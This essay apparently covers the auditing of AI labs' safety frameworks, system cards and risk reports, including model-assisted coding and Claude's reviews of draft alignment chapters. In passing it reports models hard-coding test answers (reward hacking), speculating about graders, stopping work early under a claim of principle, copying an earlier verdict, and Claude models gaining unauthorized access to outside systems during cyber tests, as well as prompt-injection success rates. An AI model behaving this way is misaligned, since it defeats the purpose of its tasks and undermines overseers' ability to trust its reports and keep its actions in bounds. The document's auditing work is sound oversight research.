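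### Which way the commitments moved

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, including those by xAI, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This excludes 173 commitments that the companies added. If those are counted as material changes, the share falls to slightly less than half. Zhu also coded a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

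OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently reducing risks. Zhu counted 30 weakened commitments, 2 strengthened and 10 new ones in that revision. OpenAI's statement could still be accurate, because it concerned one part of the framework and a count of commitments does not measure how much protection they provide.

On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu reports a p-value of .022 for this difference, but the test treats changes from the same revision as independent. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, which is some evidence of a real difference, though four of the eight had at most four strengthenings each.

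On the lenient count, the difference almost disappears, at 33% against 30%. Companies left out weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings. They were more likely to describe weakenings vaguely, partially announcing 37% of them compared with 22% of strengthenings. The finding that labs are less open about weakenings therefore depends on the distinction between clear and vague announcements, which was the hardest judgement in the audit.

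### How reliable the coding was

Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, helped with the first pass over 710 commitments. For each one, it had to quote the wording from both versions and from the company's account, or record that there was none. Zhu verified all 2,130 entries against the documents, which rules out invented quotations but not misreadings.

Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows, including all the material changes on which the model had reported low confidence. Zhu corrected only 4 codes for what had happened to a commitment, but 56 for whether the company had announced the change. Forty-six of those 56 went from "silent" to "partially announced". Many of these were not model errors, because the model's original instructions had no category for partial announcements. Zhu added one the next day.

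Zhu checked a sample of 45 of the other 466 rows and changed one. The same model then coded all 710 rows again three times, under the new instructions and without seeing any earlier codes. On 249 rows, at least one run differed from the existing codes.

Zhu reread all of these rows and had fresh copies of the model code them again without seeing the result. Where the two codings disagreed, Zhu checked the documents again. These steps changed 125 announcement codes, 84 of them from silent to partially announced. Zhu had accepted the Microsoft row in the table above without checking it individually. It remained coded as "announced" until all three runs flagged that "adjusting" gave no direction.

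The model's later runs also corrected Zhu's account of what had changed. Zhu had agreed with the first pass, which listed OpenAI's promise of external access as removed, but all three later runs found the weaker clause that had replaced it.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far coders agree beyond what chance would produce. If D is the share of cases on which they disagree and C is the share on which they would disagree by chance, then

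alpha = 1 − D / C

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the 249 disputed rows, the fresh copies of the model agreed with Zhu 93% of the time about whether a change was material, but alpha was only 0.43 because the agreement expected by chance was already high. About 93% of those rows were material, so two coders who applied that label at random to 93% of rows would disagree on only 2 × 0.93 × 0.07, or about 13%, of them. The observed disagreement rate of 7% is roughly half of that.

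Zhu also gave a sample of 50 rows to two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows alpha for each kind of judgement. The last row covers only changes for which a company had published an account.

| Judgement | Between the three re-runs | Opus 5.5 and the final codes | Sonnet 5.5 and the final codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the change was material | 0.92–0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
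| What happened to the commitment | 0.90–0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether the company announced it | 0.76–0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The last two figures are below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. They are also imprecise, because only 33 of the 50 rows required this judgement. Almost all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced. The model was reliable at identifying what had changed, but much less reliable at judging whether a vague sentence had disclosed it.

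Anthropic's old policy, for example, committed the company, in certain circumstances, to "delete model weights", the files that make up a trained model. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. In its post, the company explained that the new policy "aims to adopt more realistic unilateral commitments", but did not mention deleting weights. Zhu first coded the removal as partially announced and later as announced, reasoning that the post had disclosed the removal of such commitments as a group. Another reader could reasonably disagree, since nobody could learn from the post that this particular commitment had been removed.

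The revisions to the codes affected some findings far more than others:

| Finding | After the first adjudication | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Strict silent revision rate | 67% | 64% |
| Lenient silent revision rate | 53% | 30% |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 77% | 75% |
| Weakenings silent on the strict count | 75% | 70% |
| Strengthenings silent on the strict count | 50% | 52% |

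The strict rate barely changed because it treats silent and partially announced changes alike, and most of the corrections switched a change from one of those codes to the other. The lenient rate fell by almost half. If Zhu had stopped after the first adjudication, the paper would have reported that labs left more than half of their changes out of their accounts entirely. An earlier difference between accounts written as prose and as lists also became too weak to distinguish from chance.

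The audit's main limitation is that no human coded any of the documents independently of Zhu, who also devised the rules, expected to find silent changes and settled every disagreement. To Zhu's credit, the corrections mostly went against that expectation. The other coders were all Claude models, and models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found. Agreement among the Claude coders shows that several models apply the rules in the same way, but not that a person would.

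A Claude model also judged the policy of Anthropic, the company that made it. The results show no obvious sign of favoritism, since Anthropic's two traced revisions had high shares of weakenings (82% and 93%). The re-runs started from the original list of commitments, so they did not test whether the model would divide the documents the same way a second time, and the silent revision rate depends on that division.

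The redlined revision is a small test of recall. It marked nine passages with non-editorial changes, and each belonged to one of the five changes Zhu had found, so the trace had missed nothing material. An auditor can run the same test on any pair of versions with an ordinary text-comparison program, checking that the model's findings account for every difference. This would probably work less well after a complete rewrite, because almost every line would be different.

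Zhu's paper also contains minor contradictions. It gives the number of Anthropic revisions as seven in one place but lists eight in another. The total of 306 changes to existing commitments is one less than the sum for the individual revisions, because two tables give different figures for a Google DeepMind update. Neither error affects the conclusions, but a consistency audit could have caught both before publication.

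### Audits by people

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks by hand on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed everything. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 54%.

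These scores measure how much a company promises in its framework, not whether the framework is consistent or whether the company follows it. But xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the study, so the researchers compared the old and new versions too. They found that xAI had replaced a commitment to external testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function".

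Zhu's audit reached similar conclusions about these revisions, but the two studies aren't independent, because Zhu's worked examples for the coding included several changes that Stelling and colleagues had identified. A stronger test would have people code a fresh set of revisions and compare their codes with the model's.

People also have to draw lines between vague categories. Stelling and colleagues had to decide whether a framework addressed a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%), and they revised their scores until few disagreements remained. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can at least see where they would have decided differently. Keeping hand-assigned scores up to date also takes a lot of work. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy received the study's top score, but the company has since replaced it with a version containing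 86 material changes.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, takes a third approach with a tracker called Watchtower. Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that it logs both changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them, so it can catch problems that a comparison of versions would miss. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

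In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general criterion of acceptable risk and published no account of the change. Zhu's method found this revision, but it could not have found the earlier release because it does not compare a policy with what the company does. Watchtower does not measure what share of changes it catches or how often its entries are right, so its log is more useful for finding cases than for estimating how common they are.

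### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a revised framework and a justification within thirty days of any "material modification", a term the law does not define. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

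The EU's Code of Practice has more detailed requirements for the companies that sign it. They must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. When they update a framework, they must include a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong thing. A company can justify a revision at length without identifying the commitments it changed, and a changelog can explain "how" a framework changed in a line as general as Microsoft's. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three traced revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. There are too few revisions to tell whether the law had any effect, but there is no sign that it made companies' accounts more complete. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.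 A redline would satisfy this requirement, although Zhu acknowledges that a company could technically comply by marking every edit and leaving readers to find the important ones.

Which document the rules cover also matters. Gallagher points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, which is shorter than its Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant with this framework because it is so easy to follow. The framework's changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them, so Zhu could read the changes the company reported but could not check them.

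Saved copies are therefore more useful to an auditor than a better changelog. With both versions, a program can produce the redline that the company did not publish, and a model can sort the changes by their effect. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the most serious risk levels it describes. Anyone who keeps a copy of the old text can compare it with the replacement, however OpenAI describes the changes.

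## Checking system cards, risk reports and evaluation reports against their evidence

An auditor can compare a safety framework with its previous version. A system card reports test results, which an auditor would naturally compare with the underlying data, but labs rarely release that data. An outsider can still check a card's conclusions against its own tables, and the tables against the company's other cards. Checking the tables against the data requires a reviewer who works at the company or has been given access by it.

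### A correction that missed the caption

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for its new models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. One chapter covers reward hacking, in which a model completes a task through a loophole that defeats the task's purpose, for example by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. Anthropic gave the models programming tasks that they could not solve honestly, because of a hidden bug or a missing component, and counted how often they cheated. It ran the tasks both with minimal instructions and with a prompt that told the model not to hard-code answers and to report any infeasible task.

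Anthropic originally reported that the prompt cut Opus 4's rate of cheating from 47% to 5%. On 5 August, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.1, gave Opus 4's rates as 51% and 19%, and explained in a footnote that the 5% had been an error. The two published documents contradicted each other for 28 days, until Anthropic corrected the original card on 2 September.

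| Model | Original, minimal instructions | Original, with prompt | Corrected, minimal instructions | Corrected, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 47% | 5% | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 10% | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% | 78% | 80% |

The error affected a conclusion as well as a number. The original caption noted that the prompt had reduced cheating more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4, and inferred that Opus 4 might be the easier model to steer. The corrected figures reverse the order:

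Opus 4: 51 / 19 ≈ 2.7

Sonnet 4: 51 / 7 ≈ 7.3

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, as corrected in September, still has the old caption under the new table. In the table, Sonnet 4 cheated less than Opus 4 with the prompt, but according to the caption, Opus 4 "performed best".

The start of the chapter probably contains another figure left over from the old data. Anthropic states there that hard-coding fell by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4, compared with Sonnet 3.7. The card gives no formula, but averaging the six rates in each row of the full original table gives falls of 68% and 70%, which match the stated figures once rounding is allowed for. The corrected table gives 61% and 69%. Rounding could raise the Opus 4 figure to 63% at most, so the 67% seems to come from the original table.

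A caption in the addendum is also wrong. In it, Anthropic describes Sonnet 4 as the model least prone to reward hacking "across all categories", but Opus 4.1 had a lower rate in one of the six columns, at 10% against 13%. In another footnote in the addendum, Anthropic discloses that the original card also showed two scores incorrectly in a test of whether models can evade the screening of DNA orders. The September change log does not mention that error.

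Anyone can find all of these conflicts by comparing the documents and doing a little arithmetic, but this would not have revealed the original mistake. Until August, the table, the caption and the average all agreed, so an audit of the public text would have passed them, much as Dong's fixed program passed reports whose records all contained the same wrong result.

### What to check in an evaluation report

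Four questions cover most of what an outsider can test:

1. What is each percentage a share of?
2. Which version of the model produced it?
3. Under what conditions did the test run?
4. Does the stated conclusion follow from the numbers?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is useful for the first question because of its chapter on prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page. One table gives the percentage of 129 simulated web environments in which an attack succeeded. The possible percentages are about 0.8 points apart, so the GRIM test applies. Two of the table's sixteen percentages, 74.2% and 10.8%, are impossible for 129 environments. The nearest possible values to 74.2% are 73.6% and 74.4%.

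The explanation is probably in the text above the table, where Anthropic says it counted only injections the model had viewed. If a model viewed the injection in 128 environments, 95 successes would give 74.2%. A program that read only the table would have raised two flags that a reader of the whole page could dismiss.

Sometimes another document explains an apparent inconsistency. In a test of attacks on coding agents, the Opus 4.8 card gives a success rate of 7.03% for "1 attempt" in 40 scenarios. One attempt in each of 40 scenarios cannot produce that figure. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the 7.03% and described it as the share of all attempts that succeeded, with 200 attempts per scenario. The denominator was therefore about 8,000 attempts.

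One figure in the Opus 4.8 card has no such explanation. Anthropic tested whether models could run covert influence campaigns, using nine simulations per scenario and 70 success criteria, which gives 630 marks. Seven of the eight completion rates in the table match a whole number of passes out of 630. The 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not, because 263 passes give 41.7% and 264 give 41.9%. Partial credit, a lost simulation or a figure carried over from an earlier version of the test could account for it. An auditor should record the flag as unresolved but trivial, since the discrepancy is at most a tenth of a percentage point.

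Small denominators can also make noise look like a result. On one test of computer use, safeguards seemed to make Opus 4.8 easier to attack, raising the success rate from 50.0% to 57.1%. The test had only 14 cases, and Anthropic explains in a footnote that a single case went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic describes the model's 0% on the browser test as an improvement on Opus 4.8's 0.08%. With ten attempts in each of 129 environments, 0.08% is one successful attack out of 1,290.

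Claims about rank depend on which models are in the table. According to the Sonnet 5 card, coding attacks on the model succeeded 0.09% of the time with safeguards on, the lowest rate of any model tested. The Opus 4.8 card lists a rate of 0.0% for Claude Mythos Preview. The two cards appear to report the same test, since their figures for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 are identical. The Sonnet 5 claim is true of the models in its table, but the table omits Mythos Preview, an earlier model that appears to have done better.

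The second question, about model versions, matters because a lab tests many snapshots of a model during training. Both cards say that results come from the final snapshot unless otherwise specified, but the exceptions are important. For its biological tests, Anthropic reports the highest score by any snapshot of Sonnet 5, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training. The influence-campaign rates also come from helpful-only models, and the released versions refused those tasks almost from the start. Two rates in one card may therefore describe models that behave very differently.

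Changes in test conditions explain many apparent contradictions between cards. The Claude 4 card reports that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of harmful requests, and the addendum gives 97.27% for the same model. Anthropic explains that it had updated the test and run it only in English. The Opus 4.8 card reports that browser attacks succeeded against the model with safeguards in 3.9% of environments. The Sonnet 5 card gives a figure of one in 129 for the same model, tested with newer safeguards.

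Errors in describing test conditions are harder for an outsider to catch than errors in numbers, because a wrong description may not contradict anything else in the document. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section, which changed how much text the model was said to be able to process during the test. A more serious error concerned ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles, but it had used a mixture of the public training and test puzzles. Only someone who knew what was in the training data could have found that mistake. Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on puzzles the model had not trained on.

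The last question takes the most judgement. In the executive summary of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model resisted prompt injection somewhat less well than Opus 4.7, but says that applying safeguards "closes the gap between the models in practice". The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.7, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 4.7, safeguards |
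|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.34% | 2.09% | 0.43% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 0.46% | 5.11% | 0.61% |
| Web browser | 31.5% | 40.0% | 0.5% | 4.2% |

With safeguards, attacks still succeeded almost five times as often against Opus 4.8 as against the comparison model in coding, and eight times as often in computer use. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 was more robust even without safeguards, so there was no gap to close. The coding section itself describes the result as "a slight regression".

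Anthropic could defend the summary. Safeguards narrowed the gaps in percentage points, and real attackers seldom get to tune their attacks against a known target, as the testers did. But the tables don't support the word "closes". The same chapter also understates Opus 4.8's robustness, placing it between that of Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 "across evaluated surfaces", although Opus 4.8 did better than both in the browser test without safeguards.

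When a conclusion refers to a threshold, the auditor also needs the definition in force at the time. In Anthropic's earlier cards, the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" a capable team develop catastrophic new biological or chemical weapons. By the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had revised its safety framework, and the threshold was whether the model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes that its earlier arguments hold under either wording. Read literally, though, the new definition is harder to meet, because a model could significantly help a team without being able to replace an expert. "Below the threshold" may therefore mean different things in different cards.

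### Claude's reviews of draft system cards

Anthropic has also used a model to check drafts of the alignment chapters in its system cards against evidence that outsiders cannot see. These chapters report whether a model deceives users, hides its abilities or undermines safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, reviewed the chapter for the Opus 4.8 card. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft and access to many internal Slack channels, which contained the vast majority of the staff's discussion of the assessment. It could also direct other agents to help it search.

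In the prompt, Anthropic asked the reviewer whether the draft contained material misrepresentations, left out important concerns or otherwise fell short. It wanted high-level points rather than minor mistakes, and a short opinion that it could publish. It said it did not want to reveal commercially sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it could not substantiate, but otherwise wanted to be as transparent as possible.

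Mythos Preview found the draft "broadly accurate and candid", with no false statements and no omissions in bad faith. It raised three points:

- During training, Opus 4.8 had increasingly speculated about how graders would score its work. The draft concluded that this had not affected its behavior, but no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, in which a model behaves as its graders want in order to score well.
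- Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. The draft could have connected users' reports of early stopping with evidence from the model's internal activity that it recognised the shortcut.
- The draft made a claim about transcripts from late in training. The reviewer recommended confirming that someone had checked the released version of the model.

Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming. It did not address the other two points in its published reply.

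The reviewer identified a missing test, a missing connection and a claim that needed confirmation. All three weaken the draft's argument, but none is a contradiction in the strict sense or makes any sentence in the draft false. The third point is the checklist's question about model versions, which a reader with only the published card would have had no reason to ask.

Mythos Preview also carried out the Sonnet 5 review a month later, with nearly the same prompt, and again found no material misrepresentations. According to Anthropic, it identified two matters that staff had flagged internally but that the draft did not fully reflect. One was a pattern called "approval-shortcutting", which the review does not define. The other was that Sonnet 5 had become worse in more categories of narrow harm than the prose conveyed, although a chart showed them all. The reviewer also found one passage worded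 more gently than the internal account, but considered this within the writers' discretion.

The reviewer's last point favored the company. The draft did not yet mention that most of the bad behavior in the automated tests had appeared only under deliberate pressure. This is some evidence that the reviewer was looking for inaccuracy in general, not just for ways to make the model look worse.

A reviewer who can read internal staff discussions should be better able to notice what a draft leaves out. Every system missed such omissions in Litvak's test. Anthropic has since extended the practice beyond system cards, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

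### How far to trust these reviews

To its credit, Anthropic itself reports most of the reasons for caution. The first is that when Mythos Preview came across its earlier review of the Opus 4.7 card in the internal channels, it produced a very similar review instead of starting afresh. Anthropic now tells it to avoid such material and where to be careful. The instruction may work, but the episode shows that the reviewer can adopt a verdict it has read. The channels also contain the opinions of the people who wrote the draft, and the reviewer can't avoid all of those without also missing evidence it needs.

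Anthropic also published a revised version of the Sonnet 5 review, written after a staff member briefly discussed the chapter's intended scope with the reviewing model. The original review raised a minor concern that the draft left out two regressions in how Sonnet 5 responds to suicidal users, a subject Anthropic considers outside the chapter's scope. It also raised a concern that the draft said too little about Sonnet 5 leaking confidential information unprompted. After looking further, the reviewer concluded that such leaks had not become more common overall.

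Both changes may have been right. A human reviewer would also correct a misunderstanding about scope, and Anthropic disclosed the original concerns. But the institution under review persuaded its reviewer to narrow the findings, and readers can't check the second change because they can't see the transcripts.

Readers outside the company can't judge most of the findings either. The reviewer quotes neither the gently worded passage nor the internal account it softens, so they can't tell whether the difference matters. The Sonnet 5 review ends by stating that Anthropic "has reviewed these observations", which leaves open whether Anthropic changed anything. Publishing both quotations for each point, with redactions where necessary, would make the reviews much more useful.

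Another problem is that the reviewer belongs to the same family as the models under review and helped produce the evidence. Mythos Preview was one of two models that ran the automated behavioral tests of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to summarize several hundred thousand training transcripts. If these models overlooked some kind of bad behavior, Mythos Preview might well fail to notice that the draft omits it, since models tend to make the same mistakes. Models can also favor their own work. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the models it tested preferred their own output to better human work.

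The prompt limits the reviews to the alignment chapter, so they did not cover the claim that safeguards close the gap with Opus 4.7, which rests on a different chapter. An instruction to ignore minor mistakes might also lead a reviewer to skip a wrong digit in a table, though one wrong digit in the Claude 4 card reversed the ranking of two models.

Neither card gives the reviewer's precision or recall, so readers can't tell how much to trust a finding of "no false statements". Anthropic could measure recall with little effort by planting errors in a near-final draft and counting how many the reviewer finds. It could change a few rates, attribute a result to the wrong snapshot, and delete a concern that staff had discussed at length. Deletions would be especially informative, because the main advantage of internal access is that it lets a reviewer find omissions.

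### What METR's reviewers could judge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Its human reviewers mainly assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the conclusion that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version would leave out.

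For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also drew on its own evidence, including measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete and preliminary results from unreleased tests. Comparing Anthropic's documents with one another could not have supplied this evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research and development. METR then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the report.

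The most instructive review, from October 2026, is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In the August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

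A consistency audit would have struggled to reach that judgement, because the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disagreed about why. The reason matters because if risk is low only because models are weak, the conclusion becomes less reliable with each stronger model, however good the documents are. The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Settling that doubt would require knowing how the tests would have turned out with a more dangerous model, which no document records.

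Jurkovic and colleagues based some of their judgement on examples withheld from the published report. The examples suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence implied. An auditor with only the public version would have found nothing wrong, because the text was consistent without the examples.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with the report that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because such a threshold is meant to give notice before a danger arrives. A checker that treated "low risk" and "threshold crossed" as contradictory would have wrongly flagged an inconsistency.

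The reviewers worked under different terms:

| Reviewer | Material available | Anthropic's control over the review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May and June 2026 | Near-final drafts and many internal Slack channels | Chose the reviewer, its access and the prompt; discussed one review with it before publication |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
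| METR, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

In October, METR's human reviewers had less access to Anthropic's records than Claude had been given in the spring, and they described their review as relatively lightweight, but their criticism was much sharper. Anthropic had asked Claude whether a draft fairly summarised what staff believed, while METR asked whether staff had good enough reasons to believe it. The documents also differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of people and models, but it does suggest that the question a reviewer is asked can matter more than how much the reviewer can read.

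Greater access also led to more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help its competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the published argument is missing evidence, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows. Researchers at both organizations could see the evidence, but they were unsure how to interpret much of it.

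An outside review can also expose gaps in the records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts, relying on an AI agent to find the relevant ones, but the agent missed a set. Anthropic found the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, while assembling transcripts for METR in August.

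Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall, because the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 100% and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the search.

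## Checking a forecaster's record

Outsiders can rarely see the evidence behind a system card, but the outcomes of most forecasts eventually become public. Some forecasters publish a tally of their hits and misses, and an auditor can check whether that tally is accurate. An auditor can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other before any outcome is known.

### Probabilities that cannot stand together

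Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell tickets that each pay one dollar if a particular event happens, at a price in dollars equal to the event's stated probability. If the forecaster's probabilities contradict one another, a bettor can trade these tickets for a guaranteed profit.

Suppose the forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance. A bettor sells the forecaster two tickets, one that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, for $0.60 + $0.50 = $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bettor keeps $0.10 whatever happens.

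The same method works with deadlines. A 30% chance that something will happen by the end of 2027 is inconsistent with a 20% chance that it will happen by the end of 2030. The bettor sells the 2027 ticket for $0.30 and buys the 2030 ticket for $0.20. If the event happens by the end of 2027, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If it happens between 2028 and 2030, only the bettor's 2030 ticket pays. The bettor makes at least $0.10 in every case.

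| Rule | Condition | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% for A, 50% for not A |
| Deadlines | P(A by the earlier date) ≤ P(A by the later date) | 30% by 2027, 20% by 2030 |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 80% for A, 70% for B, 40% for both |
| Conditionals | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 50% for A, 40% for B if A, 30% for both |
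| Expected evidence | P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) + P(B if not A) × P(not A) | 50% for A; 40% for B if A and 20% if not; 45% for B |

In the conjunction example, A fails at most 20% of the time and B at most 30%, so both must happen at least 50% of the time.

These rules apply only to forecasts held at the same time about the same event. A forecaster who in January gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2027, and in October gave 20% by 2030, may have learned something in between. Flagging an honest update like this as an inconsistency is a typical false alarm. A change of definition can also cause one, for example if the first forecast counts any AI that can do office work as "human-level" and the second also requires physical work. Rounding can also push a total slightly above 100%.

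### Testing AI forecasters for consistency

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into an automated test:

1. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and had a model generate 1,000 more from news articles. All had known answers from mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended.
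2. GPT-4o turned these into sets of logically related questions, such as a question and its negation, or two questions and their conjunction. A model also rated how relevant the paired questions were to each other, to avoid asking about a company's value if a distant country's rice harvest grows.
3. Another call to a model rejected sets that did not fit the rule, for example if the second question was not a true negation of the first.
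4. The forecaster answered each question separately.
5. A program scored each set of answers by the profit that a bettor could guarantee.

The score assumes a market in which each purchase or sale moves the price against the bettor. If p is the probability of an event and q is the probability of its opposite, then

score = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

For 60% and 50%, the score is about 0.01. The profit is smaller than the $0.10 above because the bettor's trades move the prices to about 55% and 45%, where no certain profit remains. Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, so 50% and 51%, which score 0.0001, would not count. The same gap produces a higher score when a probability is near 0 or 1. For example, 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but their score is 0.057 because a small difference in probability near zero is a large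 difference in the odds.

They then compared each model's consistency with its accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The table gives violation rates for OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, and correlations across all the forecasters that scored below 0.25. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

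| Rule | o1-mini violations, site questions | o1-mini violations, news questions | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence (includes deadlines) | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditionals | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
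| All ten rules | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlation for conditionals is strong, but the one for negation changes sign between the two sets of questions. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so the ten rules together predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam that doesn't test forecasting.

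Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o-mini that asked itself related questions, then replaced its answers with probabilities whose inconsistencies a bettor could no longer exploit for profit. It broke the rules used for the correction less often, but did not reliably improve on other rules or on the Brier score. A forecaster can satisfy the negation and expected evidence rules perfectly with useless forecasts, by answering 50% to every question.

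The violation rates are out of date. In August, De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters "now understand probabilities add to 100%", and in November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, so conditionals would be the most interesting rule to retest. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists consistency checks that need no outcome as a current evaluation method, but it can't replace rerunning the test on today's models.

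An auditor can ask an AI forecaster new questions, as this test did, but can apply the rules to an institution's published forecasts only where they cover related events. A language model could help by searching years of reports for pairs of related forecasts, which the auditor could then check with arithmetic.

### Turning prose into a list of forecasts

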